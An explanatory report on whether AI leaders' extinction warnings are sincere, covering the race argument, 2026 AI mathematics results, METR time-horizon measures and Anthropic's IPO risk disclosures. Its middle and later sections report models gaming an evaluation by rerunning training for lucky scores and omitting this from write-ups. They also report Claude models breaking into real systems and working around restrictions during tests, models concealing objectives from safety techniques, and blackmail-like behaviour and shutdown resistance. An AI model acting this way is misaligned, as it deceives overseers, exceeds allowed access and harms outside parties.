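It is harder to estimate how much Coxon gave up by leaving Anthropic, and nobody has published a figure. He had been there for only four months and left two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could benefit if his warning made investors more excited about AI in general. But Stanciuc reports that Coxon was leaving the industry. If he stays out, the pay he gives up over the next few years could easily exceed the value of the shares.

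Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter that got more than ten million views. Notebookcheck's *The world is in peril* notes that his warnings extended well beyond AI. That makes his resignation weaker evidence of a specific fear that AI will kill everyone.

Some people also give up much less than others by leaving. Sherwood News points out that long-serving OpenAI employees could sell some of their shares in February 2024, when investors valued the company at $86 billion, up from about $20 billion in 2022. Those who resigned later that year were often already rich, and could easily find another job or raise money for a start-up. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company they started has made them billionaires. They may have been sincere, but they didn't show it by giving up money.

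#### Those who stayed

A person can also show sincerity by saying something that hurts their own employer. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger added that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. This is a strange thing to say publicly when your employer is about to sell shares and its reputation depends on safety. Hubinger took less risk than he would have at most companies, though, since Amodei soon said he mostly agreed with Coxon too.

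### Sincere but biased

Some critics, including Karpf and Seymour, accept that the speakers are sincere but keep their objections. Samrat X and Sharma argue that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone anyway.

People can sincerely hold a belief partly because it suits them. Sutskever and Brockman admitted something like this in September 2017, when they told Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return within two or three years "drive our decisions". Money is only one such motive. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman owned no equity in OpenAI as of February 2026 and earned $76,001 there in 2024. But he was already worth billions through other investments, and running the company that builds AGI would bring him enormous power and fame.

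These motives don't all encourage alarm. An AI executive has a motive to believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful and dangerous enough to need a careful company like theirs, but not so dangerous that the company should close. Motivated belief could therefore explain why many executives expect superintelligence soon and consider it risky, but still think they should build it. It does not explain why Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic, or why Hinton, who has left the industry, gives odds similar to Hubinger's.

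Agreement among a company's staff that AGI is coming soon may also partly reflect whom the company hires. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks with people to "see how they react to it", because many found the idea "completely bonkers" and he thought it was important that they were comfortable with it. If a company hired 40 of the 100 applicants who expect AGI soon and 40 of the 900 who don't, half of its new staff would expect AGI soon, compared with a tenth of the applicants.

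About 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, but only about 16 remained by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". If the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, those who remain will seem calmer than the group the company hired.

Finally, many of these people influenced one another. Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his 2015 posts and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the same institute under its new name. Altman, Amodei and Legg can all be sincere without having reached their views independently. Correct ideas spread this way too, but agreement among people who learned an argument from the same source is weaker evidence for it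 than agreement among people who reached it separately.

Even an unbiased belief can be wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AI should consistently win programming competitions. None of this happened by 2020. AI has since done the last two, but robotics remains unsolved. In a progress report in the same email, Sutskever promised that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Such inputs still fool models. Sutskever was asking Musk for money, so he had a reason to sound confident, but he is unlikely to have set a deadline seven weeks away unless he thought OpenAI could meet it.

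### Why build it, then?

People who doubt the warnings often ask why anyone would build something that they thought might kill everyone. The usual answer is the race argument:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. It is more likely to go well if careful people build it first.
3. We are more careful than our competitors.
4. So we should build it, and quickly enough to stay ahead.

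Altman's May 2015 email contains the first two steps, with Google as the competitor. Stanciuc calls the result a trap, because a company that stopped alone would give the lead to whoever worries least.

Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe depends on what a careful company and its less careful competitor do:

| | Competitor slows down | Competitor races |
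|---|---|---|
| **Careful company slows down** | 5% | 25% |
| **Careful company races** | 10% | 20% |

If the competitor races, the careful company reduces the danger from 25% to 20% by racing too. But if it can trust the competitor to slow down, it reduces the danger from 10% to 5% by slowing down too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. An agreement that each company can check could let both slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, as one would expect of people in this position. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

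A company that cares more about winning than about the extra five percentage points of danger would race no matter what its competitor did. It might still call for an agreement, hoping that others would keep to it. The race argument shows that a sincere person could have a reason to build what they fear, but anyone can make that argument, so making it is not evidence of sincerity.

Critics mostly attack the second and third steps. If the careful company makes everyone else go faster, the 20% in the table might be 30%, and the company should then stop even if its competitor does not. Yudkowsky and Soares say they gave OpenAI's founders roughly this advice. History gives the critics' argument some support. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly to keep Google from getting there first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, so there are now three companies in the race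 instead of one. Legg anticipated the problem in 2011, when he said that large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off an arms race.

The third step is suspicious because nearly everyone in the race believes it of themselves. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but they also feared that Musk might become the dictator. Coxon told Axios there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

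Coxon and Hubinger share a fear, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. One researcher's resignation hardly slows a company, so Hubinger may reasonably think he does more good working on alignment from the inside. Coxon thinks companies under pressure to race will have to cut corners, whatever their staff intend, though he says he has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead.

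## What AI systems can and cannot do at the end of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. At about the same time, the best public models did ordinary work at a research group less well than its employees did. Whether superintelligence is near depends a good deal on whether AI research is more like solving those mathematical problems or more like that ordinary work.

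### Mathematics and computer science

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves, given its starting state and the forces on it. Engineers use them constantly, but nobody knew whether they always give a sensible answer. The worry was that they could predict "blowup", in which a small part of the fluid would move infinitely fast, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

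A whirlpool could cause blowup, in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite. Stretching a spinning column of fluid makes it thinner, so it spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, slows it down. Mathematicians wanted to know whether stretching could ever overcome viscosity enough to cause blowup, and a single example would prove that it could. OpenAI's AI agents found one, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out. An outside force drives it, and the prize rules require that force to be smooth because, as Quanta Magazine notes, ungainly forces can make fluids behave oddly. Real water would not reach infinite speed because it is made of molecules, which the equations ignore.

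OpenAI used an unreleased model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It used roughly 10,000 agents, which found the answer in about 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or nearly 500 years of full-time work for one person. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, the proof-checking software, and verifying it.

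Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of about 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes and 300 billion for everything the agents attempted. He estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would put Navier–Stokes at about $6.5 million. The effort resembles Amodei's "country of geniuses" in that a company paid for thousands of copies of a model and got a major discovery within days. But the agents used more than half of the tokens on other problems, including Millennium problems that they did not solve.

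The agents may also have had a human hint. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on a rival proof with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He told Live Science that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen their work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger, heavily AI-assisted result in which the fluid blows up with no outside force.

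#### The October results

OpenAI's 6 October release contained 706 significant results, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as planning delivery routes, are too hard to solve perfectly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many such problems the standard approximations are already the best that any fast method can guarantee, unless P equals NP, which almost no one believes. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her assessment is evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people have already written.

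Later in October, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had assumed to be true. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver must choose "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, which is more than a million for 20 variables and about 10^30 for 100. Faster methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. Under the hypothesis, no method could reduce it below some fixed fraction of n, so each added variable would always multiply the work by at least a constant factor.

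The exponential time hypothesis says that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it by finding algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm with no human input. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have lost their support. The new algorithms may be faster only on enormous puzzles, so they may not make any puzzle of practical size easier to solve.

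#### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. Riemann linked this irregularity to the points where a function now named after him equals zero, called its "zeros". He suspected that the zeros that matter all lie on one particular line. If he was right, the number of primes below any limit stays very close to a simple estimate.

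AI got there in about three months:

- In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. But along the way it had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, where the previous best bound was 41.6%.
- By October, AI had proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which keeps all the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts unpacked this proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).
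- On 20 November, Alpöge released the full proof, which he had found with Claude.

The full proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before, but experts must also check that the statement it verified really is the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A group of independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs the next day, and it passed. Understanding it will take longer, and when Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

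A human, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof holds up, humans could prove the hypothesis without AI in 2026, and AI's advantage was mainly speed. Still, few people expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

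AI models are improving so quickly that benchmarks soon become too easy to measure their progress. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

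In mathematics, the people who expected rapid progress were right. The results are weaker evidence against LeCun and Marcus, because both had treated mathematics as an exception to their doubts about AI.

### Work that a computer cannot check

Developers improve models' mathematics and coding skills largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This requires a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. Lean, a program that checks proofs, provides this for mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for choices of research direction.

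Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on some of this harder work for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

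*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on real tasks. Epoch is only one employer, and its work is demanding and rather specialised, but much closer to AI research than most jobs are.

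These results complicate the use of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerous AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that, when asked to prove the hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Williams, and compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium.

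An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a good early warning only if an AI that can prove it is also good at most other things. That seemed likely in 2014, when people assumed that such a proof would need a mind at least as broad as a great mathematician's. It now looks as if an AI could have the mathematical ability without the breadth. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. He also raises the possibility that proving theorems resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models better. If so, being bad at tasks like planning a wedding would not matter much to the pace of AI progress.

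### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely quoted measure of progress is the "time horizon", which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A 12-hour horizon means that the AI would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster than the person, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for 12 hours.

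METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the calculation:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of which a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes an average of the successful times (the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts). For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead.
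3. It runs an AI agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the time at which that chance is 50%.

The curve can take the form P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours, a quarter of the headline 12-hour figure.

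From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and according to Newsroom America it has recently doubled about every four. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The test contains few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses than the times for shorter tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, it is hard to estimate its limit from the few it fails.

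METR has warned since May, in its list of horizons, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Extrapolation doesn't help much either, because a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 68 hours in December if it doubled every four months, but only about 32 if it doubled every seven. In November, Kinniment and her colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

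#### How far to trust the trend

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes long tasks look quicker than they are. Counting those people would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

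A second reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so their gains since then came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

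The most serious challenge comes from data OpenAI and Google have published on how their models handle real tasks for their own staff. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with the time horizons that forecasters estimate from METR's measure and the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the forecasters' method gives 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, OpenAI's internal figure was then about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

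Part of this gap exists because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background, whereas an employee's request may depend on last week's meeting. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or freelancer, and says that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it.

Some real requests are also impossible, an objection that Naam considers. If 15% are, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With b equal to 1 in the formula, this cuts the measured horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Accounting for this would still leave a gap of about eightfold at OpenAI and tenfold at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

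His comparison gives sceptics their best quantitative argument so far, because it covers the workplaces where AI is supposed to speed up AI research. It uses little data from Anthropic, the company that reports the fastest progress, because Anthropic has published less.

### Tests of automated AI research

#### Rediscovering a method

Epoch AI tested whether models could rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the technique, 3,000 hours each of computing time on graphics chips. The models had no internet access and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

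| Model | Knew the human method? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, probably from training data | Highest score, but below the human method |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes, probably from training data | Tried the method, then abandoned it after poor results |

Sol gets 35% on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably, and the figure falls to 15% when the comparison allows equal time. Sol also seems to have reached that result by copying older methods. Fable 5 did not match the human result even when the researchers gave it the text of the original paper, so carrying out the idea well was hard too.

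Sol and Fable 5 both inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest, and their internal reasoning shows that they did this knowingly. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used models like these as researchers would have to check all their work, which would use up some of the time they saved.

#### Shadowing a paper

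Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the broader task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

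The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their judgement was poor. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer pointed out faults that the human reviewers later raised too, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of one budget unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

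Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor are well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement. They acknowledge this and recruited co-authors who disagreed with them. Some of these co-authors thought the agents had committed too early to one idea, rather than lacked creativity. Better software around the model might fix this fairly quickly by forcing the agent to reconsider.

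#### People working with AI

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this better evidence than employees' guesses about their own productivity, but the experiment covered only one task, on which researchers could measure success by timing the program.

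This fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. People can choose the questions while agents do the engineering, so the company moves faster even though no agent could run a project well by itself. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is accelerating AI research. It gives less support to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because agents would have to overcome their weak judgement within about a year. However, Sol, Fable 5 and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment are already out of date, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have done.

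### What reaches users

Outside the AI companies, much of the extra output from AI does not seem to reach customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in producing software, and someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

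Most of the additional code did not become additional results. The same was true at Anthropic, where the amount of code rose much more than the rate of progress. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the steps after an invention limit its effects. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because an AI company can use a better training method without millions of people having to download it.

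Figures for the whole economy are too coarse to support either side much. If programmers earn 2% of a country's wages and AI makes them 30% more productive, national output rises by about 0.6%. Spread over three years, that adds only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, and statisticians often revise productivity growth by more than that. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. A superhuman AI researcher could likewise exist inside one company for some time before it affected these figures.

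### Breaking into real systems

In 2026, several AI models entered other people's computers without anyone guiding each step. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

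Anthropic blamed the models as well as the setup. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It called this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

LeCun and Kaplan blamed OpenAI's instructions and poor containment for the attack on Hugging Face, and they could make an even stronger case here. The models had instructions to attack, a false account of where they were and an internet connection they should not have had. Better engineering would have prevented all four cases. Still, a human security tester who noticed that a practice target seemed to belong to a real company should stop and ask, but these models carried on.

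The simulation explains less of what Anthropic reported in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

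These cases support warnings about AI in one respect, because a system that can break into real computers has one of the abilities that a dangerous AI would need. They are poor evidence that models have lasting aims of their own, because in the four break-ins Claude was pursuing the task it had been set. It is reassuring that Claude did not conceal its actions, but that applies only to those four cases. In Epoch's research test, Sol left out of its write-up the repeated runs that had inflated its score, and Fable 5 mentioned its own repeated runs only in passing. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused.

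## Whether the companies act as if they believe the warnings

In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company risks little by publishing an essay about extinction, but investors can sue over a prospectus, so many people read it as a test of what Anthropic really believes. How Anthropic and OpenAI acted that year when caution was expensive provides other tests. An act is good evidence of belief only if a company that privately thought the danger was nonsense would have acted differently.

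### What a risk factor is for

American law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose the main risks of buying them. These "risk factors" can include competition, lawsuits and the loss of a chief executive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, reviews the disclosure document but does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that claiming otherwise is a crime.

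Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the company's filing contained a false statement about something important or misled them by leaving something out. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had hidden a serious problem and its shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $50 when the problem came to light, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion for the 980 million shares on offer. Adding a paragraph of warnings takes a lawyer a few hours, so lawyers include nearly everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

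In September, the newsletter The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because it helped the company stand out. The prospectus would be different, since officers and directors have to sign it. But the law mostly punishes a company for leaving out a danger, and hardly ever for describing one that never arrives. Once Hubinger had said publicly that he put the chance of extinction above 10%, lawyers would have wanted a warning in the document even if every director thought he was wrong. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, also considers the warning inevitable.

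### What Anthropic told investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the full sentence, which is more guarded than the headlines were. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers did not build and run it with proper safeguards. This describes what some people think, and it was plainly true after the events of September. But Anthropic also said in its own voice that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It warned too that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

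Statements about what has already happened deserve more weight, because a court could compare them with the company's records. Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It wrote that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports further admissions. AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. In one of the four break-ins during security tests, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and keys, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information.

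These admissions are good evidence that AI does much of Anthropic's research and that its models sometimes misbehave, but they don't show how likely the company's leaders think extinction is.

Anthropic also warned about the risks of self-improvement, in passages that Carpenter (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's IPO statement*. It said that a flaw in today's models could carry over into the next ones and compound with each generation, and that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. But the consequence it named for the first problem was that its "ability to deploy" advanced and useful models could suffer, which is less serious than what an alignment researcher would probably have mentioned.

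In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same process, recursive self-improvement (which he calls "closing the loop"), as the company's core plan. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

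### Candour or understatement

Reporters were struck by how much Anthropic admitted. Mills called the document "an unusually candid warning" and wrote that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen from a company going public. The risk section fills more than 90 pages, nearly a third of the document. Mills compares its length with those of other technology companies:

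| Company | Words in the risk section |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

Length is a poor measure of candour, though. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which few people consider a threat to civilisation, yet its section is more than three times as long as Meta's. Much of Anthropic's section covers financial matters, such as contracts for computing power that require minimum payments regardless of customer demand.

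Mowshowitz read the same document and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that existential risk comes up only briefly and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

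Both readings can be right, because Anthropic was far more open about extinction than other companies are but much less blunt than its own staff. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $150 billion to shareholders, more than the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised. A risk that large would belong at the front of the section, in plain words. But companies rarely attach probabilities to risk factors, and the lawyers may have made the wording milder than the executives would have.

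In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company said little about the risks to people other than investors. The main reason is that an IPO filing exists to protect people who buy shares. He proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public.

Amodei was also cautious on television. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei talked about Coxon instead, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares considers this evasive. His answer may partly reflect legal advice, since securities law restricts what executives can say ahead of a share sale.

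This caution seems hard to reconcile with the theory that companies use warnings of extinction to attract investors. If the warnings attracted investors, Anthropic should have emphasized them when raising money. But in its video for investors, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" in which people solve problems that have defeated them for millennia, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also mentioned managing the risks, but his main pitch was hopeful. Critics could reply that investors had already heard the warnings, so he did not need to repeat them.

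### Selling shares on schedule

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, and within days it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) discussed this sequence alongside the old charge of "doom marketing". In September, Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slower pace, but neither these events nor the June suggestion visibly delayed the share sale.

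Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) puts the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Anthropic sold about 956 million shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million, only 2.4% of the total, but insiders in such sales usually promise the banks to keep most of their shares for several months. By early December the shares had been trading on the Nasdaq for about two weeks, and the banks that ran the sale had until about 18 December to buy up to 147 million more.

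Dave Karpf makes the best-known argument based on the sale. He points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Limiting everyone's progress would help the company stay ahead. Karpf concludes that someone outside the industry should set the pace.

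Anthropic's lead was less secure than this suggests. Mowshowitz writes that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when its revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which he considers disappointing for this company. But a company that is losing ground can also benefit if its rivals have to slow down, so Anthropic would have had a selfish reason to want a slower race whether it was ahead or behind. We can infer little from this motive about whether Amodei was sincere, though it is still a good reason not to let him write the rules.

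Selling shares doesn't contradict a belief in the danger. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe also thinks there is an 85% chance of avoiding it, and under the race argument, careful companies need money to stay in front. Spending plans are better evidence of what a company believes. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, but had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. This is strong evidence that Anthropic believes its own forecasts of progress, because a company is unlikely to commit so much unless it expects AI to become enormously valuable soon. The commitments also make it harder to slow down, because Anthropic will have to pay for the computing power even if it has no new models.

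Outside shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic put speed ahead of safety, so its founders would find it hard to blame the stock market if it did. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

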